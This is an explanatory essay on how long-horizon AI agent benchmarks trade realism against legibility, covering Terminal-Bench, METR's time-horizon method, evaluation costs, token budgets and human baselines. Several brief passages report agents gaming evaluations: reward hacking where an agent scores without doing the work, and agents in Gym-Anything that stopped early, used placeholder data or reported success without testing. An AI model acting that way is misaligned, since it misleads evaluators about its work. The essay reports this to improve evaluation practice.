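# Realism and Legibility in Evaluations of Long-Horizon AI Agents

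## What realism and legibility mean in a test of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by typing commands in a terminal or clicking through a browser. Developers, governments and researchers test agents to find out what work they can do. More and more of these tests use long-horizon tasks, which would take a skilled person hours or more and don't divide into short, independent pieces. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a common scoring method.

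Designers want a test of AI agents to resemble real work, since otherwise a high score is little evidence that an agent could do that work. They also want outsiders to be able to understand, check and repeat the result. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, draws on a year of reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. He writes that a benchmark has to be as realistic as possible "while still remaining legible", and that this gets harder as agents take on longer work.

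### The parts of an evaluation

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave people and agents 170 software and research tasks. In one, munge_data, the agent must write a Python script to convert data files from one format to another. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, so the agent has to infer them from example files. The human time for the task is 56 minutes.

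The task consists of the instructions and the starting materials, here the example files. The environment is the computer system in which the agent works, including its files and programs. A scaffold, also called a harness, gives the model tools, carries out its commands and returns the results to it until it finishes. A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, which also limits its effort and cost. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

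The scorer decides whether the attempt succeeded. In munge_data, the scorer is code that runs in the environment, but a scorer can also be a person or another model. A good scorer looks at what the agent did and ignores what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

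The human baseline is the time and success rate of people who attempt the same task under stated conditions. Those conditions can change the baseline a great deal. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of their own code repositories and timed both the people who maintained the code and skilled contractors who had never seen it. One bug took the maintainer 5 minutes and the contractor 81, so it could count as a short task or a fairly long one depending on whose time is used.

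### Realism

Realism is how closely a task, its setting and its standard of success match the work that the score is supposed to represent. It always depends on what the score is used to claim. For example, Munge_data is a realistic test of small scripting jobs but a poor test of running a software project.

Realism is closely related to two terms from the science of measurement, construct validity and external validity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union, defines both in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Construct validity means that an evaluation measures the concept it claims to measure. External validity means that results from test conditions carry over to the real world. The guide mostly covers automated tests that are simpler than those for agents, but the definitions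 apply to both.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are unrealistic in several ways. The tasks need far less background knowledge than an average job in the middle of a larger project. The environments mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them, no other agents compete or cooperate, resources are seldom scarce, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Because code scores the solutions, they must follow a fixed format, which leaves less room for open-ended work and sensible value judgments. The researchers rated their longer tasks on 16 factors of "messiness". At equal task length, models did worse on messier tasks, but their performance improved over time at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This suggests that the missing realism distorts estimates of what models can do today more than estimates of how fast they are improving.

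### Legibility

Legibility is how readily someone outside the project can understand a result, check it, rerun it and compare it across models. It depends on a clear specification, a checkable score, an affordable rerun and comparable results. A test can have some of these properties and lack others, as Bercovich found with the task he spent the most time on.

He gave the agent an installation disc image and asked it to install Windows XP in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The agent had to create an administrator account with a given name and leave the machine running at its login screen, visible over a remote connection. The instructions were short, but the work was long because Windows XP kept opening windows that needed a mouse click. The agent had to build a custom disc with dozens of settings to suppress them, wait 30 to 60 minutes for the installation, and restart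 the machine without the disc.

The scorer searched the virtual disk for the digital fingerprints of 12 Windows files and checked that a screenshot matched reference pictures of the login screen by at least 85%. It also looked for the new account's picture, which exists only if the setup scripts have run. So the goal was clear, and an outsider could check the result. But the time limit was two hours, one of the longest in the benchmark, and the task was so slow and awkward to run that it never entered the official Terminal-Bench 1.0 set.

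According to Anthropic, a task is clearly specified if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. Anything the scorer checks should also be apparent from the task description.

Readers need more than a published pass rate to check a score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe three things that a pass or fail can hide. First, an agent may have passed by a shortcut, or failed because of a flaw in the test. Second, it may have failed because of a limitation in its scaffold, which makes the score a poor guide to its usefulness elsewhere. Third, it may have done something dangerous on the way to a good score. They argue for reading the logs, the step-by-step records of each run, so a checkable evaluation has to keep those records and let someone see them.

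The cost of a rerun depends partly on the model. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in 2026, each attempt could run for up to eight hours. One full run with Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens, and one with Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion.

The International Network requires a common scoring standard so that results can be compared. It is more flexible about how models produce their answers. Identical prompts make sense for some questions, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may have to adapt the set-up to each model. The set-up can have a large effect on an agent's score. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re tested an OpenAI model on Terminal-Bench and found that changing only its scaffold lowered accuracy by as much as 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the lower score reflected a lack of time rather than ability.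 Readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a model's score if the scaffold and budget aren't reported with it.

Official guidance on this is new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US standards agency NIST published for comment in January 2026, describes consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

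### Open Philanthropy's order of priorities

In November 2023, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for benchmarks that would measure how close AI agents were to performing consequential real-world tasks. It hoped for results that could change the minds of both experts who expected agents to overtake human professionals soon and experts who thought this was hype. By July 2024 it had granted $25 million.

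Open Philanthropy prioritized three properties, which it called the "three Cs". To explain one of them, construct validity, it gave the example of an interviewer who measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. If unhappy people say they are satisfied because it sounds better, the measurement has low construct validity. Open Philanthropy wanted these benchmarks to measure the effect that agents would have on the world in the near future, so it preferred tasks that come up in real professions, with as little simulation as possible. It held games to a higher standard because nobody knows what a given level of chess skill implies about economic impact.

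It also called for consequential tasks, with the hardest in a benchmark taking a typical expert in a fairly common and well-paid profession at least a few hours. Its extreme example was Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask an AI system to make a million dollars.

The third C was a continuous scale, on which scores rise steadily as models improve. Scores on several benchmarks had jumped from under 10% to over 50% in a short time, which gives little warning. Open Philanthropy said it was unsure how to prevent such jumps, but suggested partial credit, tasks of graded difficulty, and goals with a natural measure, such as software performance.

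To get these, it was willing to lose four other things.

| Desirable property | What Open Philanthropy would accept instead | What an outsider may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to run | Tasks that take hours, cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, or involve people | An affordable rerun |
| Cheap and objective to score | Grading by human labour and judgment | A score that is easy to check |
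| Exactly reproducible | Different outcomes when the same agent repeats a task | Confirmation from a single rerun |
| Many tasks | Ten or twenty, against 812 in the web-browsing benchmark WebArena | Precise comparison between models |

Open Philanthropy agreed that each of the four would make a benchmark more valuable, other things being equal, but expected a "fundamental tension" between them and the three Cs. The four closely match the parts of legibility, except that Open Philanthropy did not offer to give up a clear specification.

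The requirement for a continuous scale fits less neatly under realism, because it concerns how informative the scores are. It is also harder to meet with few tasks. Twenty tasks, each marked pass or fail on a single attempt, allow only 21 different totals. Partial credit can add values in between, but someone then has to decide what counts as half a success, which makes the scoring harder to defend.

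By the time Open Philanthropy published its 2025 call, *Improving Capability Evaluations*, models had begun to saturate some existing tests. The call still required construct validity, but it raised the minimum difficulty from tasks that take a typical expert a few hours to tasks that challenge the world's best experts and would probably take them days or more. It also narrowed the subject to capabilities that bear on global catastrophe. Fine-grained or continuous grading became a bonus rather than a requirement, as did compatibility with common software such as Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations. Good scientific practice became compulsory, including private test sets and clear documentation of the model, scaffold and prompts, which gives outsiders more of the information they need to interpret a result.

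### Realism, diversity and two kinds of cost

Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 task study, divides the problem differently in a January 2026 note for the evaluation group METR, describing "inherent tradeoffs between realism, diversity, fixed costs (implementation), and variable costs". His study is best known for the time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that an agent is predicted to complete half the time.

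A little arithmetic shows how his four quantities interact. Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks, each costs *f* to build and to try out on people, and each attempt by an agent costs *v*. With *k* attempts per task and *m* models, the total is

*n* × (*f* + *k* × *m* × *v*).

Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each of 170 tasks, for a total of about 1,360 attempts per model. More diversity usually means a larger *n*. More realism tends to raise *f*, *v* or both, so a designer with a fixed budget who wants longer and more realistic tasks can include fewer of them.

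Separating fixed from variable cost is useful because different people pay them. The builder pays the fixed cost *f* once, while everyone who reruns the test pays the variable cost *v* each time. A team could therefore spend heavily on a faithful copy of a workplace without raising costs for outsiders, as long as the copy is cheap to operate. Using real customers or real money in the test raises the cost for every later user.

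Automated grading also creates two problems that a bigger budget would not remove. Kwa points out that developers can train models on anything a machine can grade, and do so extensively. Models may therefore be unusually good at gradable tasks, and a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate how they perform elsewhere. The International Network warns that a decision to automate grading steers evaluators towards whatever a machine can score when they design a test. Because of these two effects, the checkable score seems to be the part of legibility that reduces realism most.

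Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists four features that the old tests shared. They used only text, they were easy to grade, the tasks were short, and human experts outperformed the models. Leading models now score so high on many such tests that the results no longer distinguish one model from another, which is called saturation. The essay recommends giving up at least one of the four features and accepting that the new benchmark will take more time and money.

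Only two of those features, short tasks and easy grading, are matters of legibility, so a designer has some choice about what to give up. Epoch AI's own collection of open mathematical problems drops the requirement that human experts can do the task, yet a program can still check the solutions. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, by contrast, the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for the human contestants. This kept a realistic standard of success but gave up machine scoring. The grading was still fairly legible because the profession had spent decades refining how it marks such work.

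### Defects that damage both

Realism and legibility compete for money and in design choices, but they are not strict opposites, since a broken task has neither. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness nobody could reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after these problems were fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold. The original score understated the model's ability to do the work and would have misled an outsider who trusted it.

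Such defects are common even in prominent benchmarks. Buchanan and colleagues found them in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order). The faulty version was therefore mostly adequate for comparing agents, but not for measuring how much of the work an agent could do.

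Real assignments are often vague, so a designer who removes every ambiguity also removes part of the job. Kwa lists the gap between well-defined and poorly defined work among the differences between METR's tasks and the real world. But a worker with a vague assignment can usually ask someone, or look around and make a reasonable choice that the client will accept. In one kind of fault that auditors found in Terminal-Bench, the instructions asked for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests looked in only one place. An agent could write a correct script and fail because it saved the file somewhere else, which a sensible employer would have accepted.

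Bercovich prefers to fix this by writing shorter instructions. He would state the desired end result once, in the words an experienced engineer would use, and leave the method to the agent. This is closer to how skilled people are given work, and it leaves fewer chances to introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests don't check.

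## What long tasks cost to build and to run

A missing save location is easy to fix once someone notices it, but noticing it takes labour. Someone has to attempt the task as an agent would and see how the scorer treats the result. This labour is part of the fixed cost. The earlier formula treated the cost of each attempt, or run, as a single amount, but it has three parts:

total cost = fixed cost + models × tasks × repeats × (inference + environment + grading).

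The fixed cost covers designing the tasks, building the environments, checking their quality and timing people on the tasks. Each run adds the cost of inference, which is what a provider charges for the text its model reads and writes. The run also needs computers for the environment, and sometimes specialised chips or paid services. Grading costs almost nothing when code does it, but much more when an expert does it by the hour.

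Testing 12 models on 20 tasks, 5 times each, takes 1,200 runs. At $1,000 a run, that would cost $1.2 million. Most published agent tests cost far less. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. At that average of $1.84 a run, the 1,200 runs would cost about $2,200.

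That average hides a wide spread. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, broke the leaderboard's model fees down by benchmark and agent. His figures give very different totals for the same 1,200 runs:

| Basis for the price | One run | 1,200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Median for USACO, a set of competitive programming problems | $0.18 | $216 |
| Average of the whole leaderboard | $1.84 | about $2,200 |
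| Median for 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified | $3.26 | about $3,900 |
| Most expensive agent on the same repairs | $32 | $38,400 |
| Assumed price of a long task | $1,000 | $1.2 million |

The leaderboard includes programming puzzles and airline bookings, which are much shorter than the work long-horizon evaluations are meant to test. In separate experiments, agents built an app for about $1,000 and a compiler for about $20,000, so $1,000 is a realistic price for longer work.

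Fees also exclude the evaluators' time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, or about 1,000 runs for each model. These could in theory be done in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people review any run that looks like reward hacking, where the agent gets a high score without doing the work.

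### Building and checking the tasks

In early 2024, METR offered outside contributors a base price of three times what it would cost to hire a person to do the task. A task that would take a software engineer ten hours at $100 an hour earned $3,000, or up to $4,500 with a bonus for qualities such as relevance and easy set-up. At the same hourly rate and multiple, the base price for a 160-hour task, about a month's work, would be $48,000. METR marked these terms as out of date in March 2024.

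A designer can sometimes write a task in less time than a person needs to do it, but checking the task is harder to shorten. METR required someone other than the designer, with no inside knowledge, to do the whole task at a normal pace and log progress about every 30 minutes. This tester looked for bugs in the scorer, ambiguous instructions, missing files and unintended shortcuts. A 20-hour task therefore needs about 20 hours of a skilled tester's time, and more if the tester finds a fault and someone has to try the repaired version.

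David Rein, a METR researcher, said in episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, that creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of the work. An alternative is to find suitable tasks in real projects. Designers still have to convert these tasks to run in a test environment, but using them may save some of the design cost and gives more confidence that the benchmark represents work people actually do.

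The fixed cost can also recur. Ten months after publishing its first set of 170 tasks, METR (2026) removed 15 of them and updated another 53. Most of the changes addressed confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. A builder who budgets only for the first release will probably leave such problems unfixed.

### Timing people

METR's human baselines come mainly from two sets of tasks. HCAST contains software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench contains seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each.

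For HCAST, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could catch cheating. It paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues then discarded failed attempts and those that broke the rules, for example by using forbidden AI tools.

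They combined the remaining times using a geometric mean so that one very slow person wouldn't dominate the result. A geometric mean multiplies the times together and takes the root. If two people take 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. Kwa estimates in a note for METR that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher.

RE-Bench instead gave people a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. An agent had to reach the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. The participants could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than unaided people would have achieved.

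Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. About half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded (286 of 558), though an appendix to their paper gives 286 successes from about 460 attempts for HCAST alone. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, the 2,529 hours would cost about $126,000 before bonuses, which fits Rein's recollection that the HCAST baselines cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Staff time is an additional cost. One reply to the online essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* puts the effort behind the HCAST and RE-Bench baselines at several researcher-years.

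The high failure rate makes the results more expensive and harder to interpret. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The bonuses also gave people a reason to guess quickly or to abandon a hard task for one where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues ignored failures partly because these reasons for failing don't apply to models.

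Researchers who count only successful attempts tend to underestimate how long a task takes, because a person who fails after six hours has still provided some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. The problem is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

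Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If half of such attempts failed after the full 160 hours, each usable completion time would cost $16,000, and getting one for each of 20 tasks would cost $320,000. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to quit their jobs to take part. A person can fit an eight-hour task into a weekend, but few employers would release a good engineer for a month.

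METR's baselines were not set up for such long tasks. It paid people for up to eight hours per task, and *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes eight hours as the effective cut-off for most attempts. By January 2026, METR had 31 tasks that it expected to take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the other 26.

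Using expert estimates instead of recorded human attempts saves a lot of money, but it weakens the comparison with people that long-horizon evaluations need, because outsiders can check a recorded attempt but must take an estimate largely on trust. Evaluators have still kept adding longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original set.

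### How a small token budget changes the result

Longer tasks also need more inference. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examined 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. This minimum rose in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. So a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

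Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI explained in March 2026 that this practice assumes a bigger budget would make little difference. The assumption used to be reasonable, because many models soon got stuck and used extra tokens without solving more tasks. Since November 2025, however, AISI has found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cybersecurity tasks.

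A token cap affects long tasks first. An agent may finish every short task well within its budget and run out of tokens halfway through a long one. The scorer then records a failure, even though the agent might have succeeded with more tokens. One of AISI's exercises, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

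AISI measured the effect by comparing budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task, using time horizons at an 80% success rate rather than 50%. With the larger budget, the estimated time horizon of the leading models on cybersecurity tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. An official who saw only the results from the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

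The token budget can also change how models compare. With more tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and newer models generally gained more than older ones. AISI's results show gaps between models widening in this way. They don't show one model overtaking another, but that could happen. Suppose Model A solves 40% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and 45% with 50 million, while Model B solves 35% and 60%. Model A leads by 5 percentage points at the smaller budget but trails by 15 at the larger one.

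Larger token budgets are expensive, though. In the example with 1,200 runs, a cap of 2.5 million tokens per run allows up to 3 billion tokens in total, and a cap of 50 million allows up to 60 billion. The bill depends heavily on the model. In September 2025, Kapoor and colleagues recorded prices per million input tokens of $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and $15 for Claude Opus 4.1, so 60 billion input tokens would cost $6,000 with Gemini and $900,000 with Claude. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, but discounts for repeated input reduce the total, and many runs would stop before reaching the cap.

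Some tests don't need the larger budget. On the healthcare test HealthBench, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and do little when feedback is weak. AISI is therefore trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. It also recommends publishing scores at several budgets, so that readers can see whether a model had reached its limit or was still improving when the test stopped.

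### Ways to save, and what each one removes

Sharing the software that runs the tests is the least harmful way to save time. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built a shared system that cut this to hours. The system also runs tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The tasks stay the same, so the results lose no realism, and outsiders can rerun the evaluations more easily.

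METR made a similar move in January 2026, when it replaced its own system with AISI's Inspect. With the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 289 minutes on the old system and 270 on the new one, a small difference given the uncertainty. But two of the five models compared scored significantly higher on the old system.

Reducing the number of repeats saves much more. If the evaluator in the example runs each task once instead of five times, the cost falls from $1.2 million to $240,000. But single runs don't show how consistently an agent succeeds. In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One run is enough for the tasks with consistent results, but it can't distinguish a reliable agent from a lucky one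 on the mixed tasks.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on 7 of a benchmark's 20 tasks and always gets the same result on the other 13. With one run per task, the total score would typically vary by about 7 percentage points between repeats of the whole test. With five runs per task, it would vary by about 3. One run may be enough for a rough comparison of very different models, but it is poor evidence that a new model is slightly better than the last.

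Evaluators can also cut costs by dropping tasks. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, enters agents in 75 past machine-learning competitions. The Lite version keeps 22 low-complexity ones. This removes the harder competitions, which are probably the most informative about long and difficult work. A good score on the Lite version is therefore weaker evidence about that work, even though its name makes it sound like the same test with fewer tasks.

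More recent research chooses tasks based on earlier results. Ndzomga keeps only tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help to rank them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks across the benchmarks he studied and mostly preserved the agents' ranking. In his hardest check, the agents used a scaffold whose results had not been used to choose the tasks. The best selection methods still put about nine in ten pairs of agents in the right order.

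The reduced sets were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score on the full benchmark, so, like the unrepaired Terminal-Bench, they are better suited to ranking agents than to measuring their ability. The method also removes tasks that almost no agent can solve yet, which in a long-horizon benchmark are often the longest. It needs a history of full runs and enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, had only four such tasks. Ndzomga recommends rerunning the full set occasionally, especially when models make a large advance.

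Evaluators can also save money by not running the agent's code. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, agents write code to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. In the full version, evaluators run that code and check its results. In PaperBench Code-Dev, they grade only the code. This avoids the computing cost of the experiments and part of the grading cost, but it also removes the check that the code works and gives the right answer. Code that looks correct but fails on real data is a common and serious problem in research. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) looks beyond machine learning and examines whether AI can reproduce science across disciplines.

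### Letting agents build the tests

The savings above mostly come from cheaper or fewer runs. Automation could reduce the fixed cost of building test environments. Preparing a single application by hand often takes an expert weeks. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used agents to turn 200 software applications into test environments with more than 10,000 tasks.

The applications were chosen using estimates of how much economic activity depends on each one, so that the collection would reflect real jobs. For each application, an agent wrote scripts to install and configure it, then looked for realistic data, such as public medical scans for a radiology program. The agent had to provide screenshots and logs showing that everything worked. A separate agent compared this evidence with a checklist and sent back any problems. To create the tasks, an expensive model wrote and tried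 out a few examples for each application, and a cheaper model used them to generate many more.

The second agent was needed because, without outside checks, agents often stopped early, filled the software with placeholder data, left it on the wrong screen, or reported success without testing anything. Screenshots exposed many of these faults regardless of what the agent reported. But both agents ran on versions of Claude Opus, so they may well have missed some of the same faults, including ones a human tester would have caught.

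Keeping construction cheap also limited the choice of software. Of about 16,600 applications, around 3,400 met the researchers' conditions, which ruled out programs that need a paid licence, an online account or special hardware. The researchers replaced excluded programs with the closest alternative they could run. This makes the tests easier for outsiders to repeat, but it leaves out the kinds of paid and online software that many people use all day at work.

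Tests that are cheap to build can still be expensive to run. Aggarwal and colleagues also made a harder set with one long task per application, often requiring more than 500 steps. The best model passed 27.5% of these tasks. Testing 12 models five times each on such a set would take 12,000 runs, ten times as many as in the earlier example.

Agents also seem to need people to decide what is worth measuring. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations for its researchers to assess. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The agents in *Gym-Anything* had an easier job because people had already chosen the software and specified what a finished environment should contain. For now, automation seems better at making many tasks of a known kind cheaper to build than at replacing the experts who design new kinds.

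## Few long tasks and wide error bars in METR's time horizon

Long tasks are so expensive to build and to time people on that even the best-known test of long-horizon agents has few of them. METR's time horizon summarizes more than a thousand attempts at software tasks as one figure, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. Readers can understand a figure such as "about five hours" without knowing any of the tasks. For the newest agents, though, the figure depends on the longest tasks in the suite, and by early 2026 there were too few of those to estimate it precisely.

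### From human times to a horizon

Once METR has a human time for every task, it runs the agent on each one several times, and code marks each run as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *P* is the agent's predicted chance of completing it, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *P* is one half. Logarithms to base 2 count doublings, so going from 1 hour to 2 is the same size step as going from 10 hours to 20. The slope *β* sets how sharply *P* falls with each doubling of *t*.

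A computer finds the *h* and *β* that best fit the agent's actual pattern of successes and failures, a method that statisticians call logistic regression. Suppose it finds a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7. The curve then gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
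| 32 hours | 20% |

The decline is gradual. This agent would fail one 2-hour task in five, yet it would complete one 32-hour task in five.

The same formula gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope of 0.7 gives 1.98, so the 80% horizon is about two doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or roughly a quarter of its length. This agent would therefore complete about four out of five two-hour tasks correctly.

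METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no higher ones. At the same slope, the 99% horizon of the 8-hour agent would be about 5 minutes. METR explains that measuring it would take many more very short tasks and that the result would be sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could reach 99% on them.

### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Suppose an agent completes three out of five tasks that each take a person 16 hours. Its success rate is 60%, but with only five tasks a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. If it completed 60 out of 100 such tasks, the interval would run from about 50% to 70%.

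The difference looks even bigger in hours. With the slope held at 0.7, an agent that succeeds on 15% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 3 hours, and one that succeeds on 95% has a horizon of about 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks. A hundred tasks would narrow the range to between 16 and 37 hours. In practice, METR also has results on shorter tasks to help place the curve, but these become less useful as agents improve, because an agent that passes nearly every task under 8 hours might have a horizon of 20 hours or of 60.

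Running the same five tasks again adds little information. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. For 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result. METR's type of curve would have predicted only about 60% if the runs had been independent. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, presumably because it lacks something the task requires.

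If the results of *k* runs of a task have a correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula treats them as equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent results. With a correlation of 0.8, for example, six runs are equivalent to only 1.2 independent results, so five tasks with six runs each provide about as much information as six independent results.

Similar tasks cause a milder version of the same problem. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and an agent's results within a family tend to be correlated. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so nine related tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

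METR accounts for all of this in its error bars by bootstrapping. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from the existing data, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and then fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

### How models outgrew the suite

METR's original suite, released in March 2025, had 170 tasks, only 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR released a second version with 31 such tasks. The 73 tasks it added all came from METR's existing HCAST collection. METR had left them out of the first version, but they had since passed its quality checks.

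| | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval) | 4h 49m (1h 50m to 21h 8m) | 5h 20m (2h 50m to 12h 9m) |
| Horizon of GPT-5 (95% interval) | 2h 18m (1h 8m to 4h 41m) | 3h 34m (1h 57m to 8h) |
| Doubling time for models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

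The additional long tasks considerably narrowed the interval around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The top of the interval was 4.4 times the central estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on the new one. The new interval still ranged from less than half a working day to one and a half working days.

The new tasks also made the trend steeper, although the models hadn't changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new doubling time is within the confidence interval of the old one, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the interval is meant to allow for an entirely new set of tasks. Since 155 of the 228 tasks came from the original suite, the two results should have been closer than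 the interval requires.

The intervals soon widened again for newer models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The lower bound is about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5, and the upper bound is 12 times as high.

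Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, but she still thought her forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative. In January she had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March the interval already included 24 hours. Such an imprecise measurement can reasonably add to the evidence that progress is fast, but as Cotra points out, it is very hard to tell strong models apart with it.

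The intervals widen because the suite has too few difficult tasks. The longest take a person about 30 hours, and when an agent passes almost everything, there are few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The estimated horizon then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In April, Lee warned that the graph might soon be obsolete. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

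### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Even with plenty of tasks, the formula would rely on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing log₂ *t* with a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline could bend anywhere, as long as longer tasks never became easier on average. All the models shared one spline, but each had its own ability level. A more detailed version also gave each task its own difficulty, since two 1-hour tasks need not be equally hard, and accounted for task families and correlated runs.

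The spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a typical 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for a model than a typical 2-minute one. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's graph.

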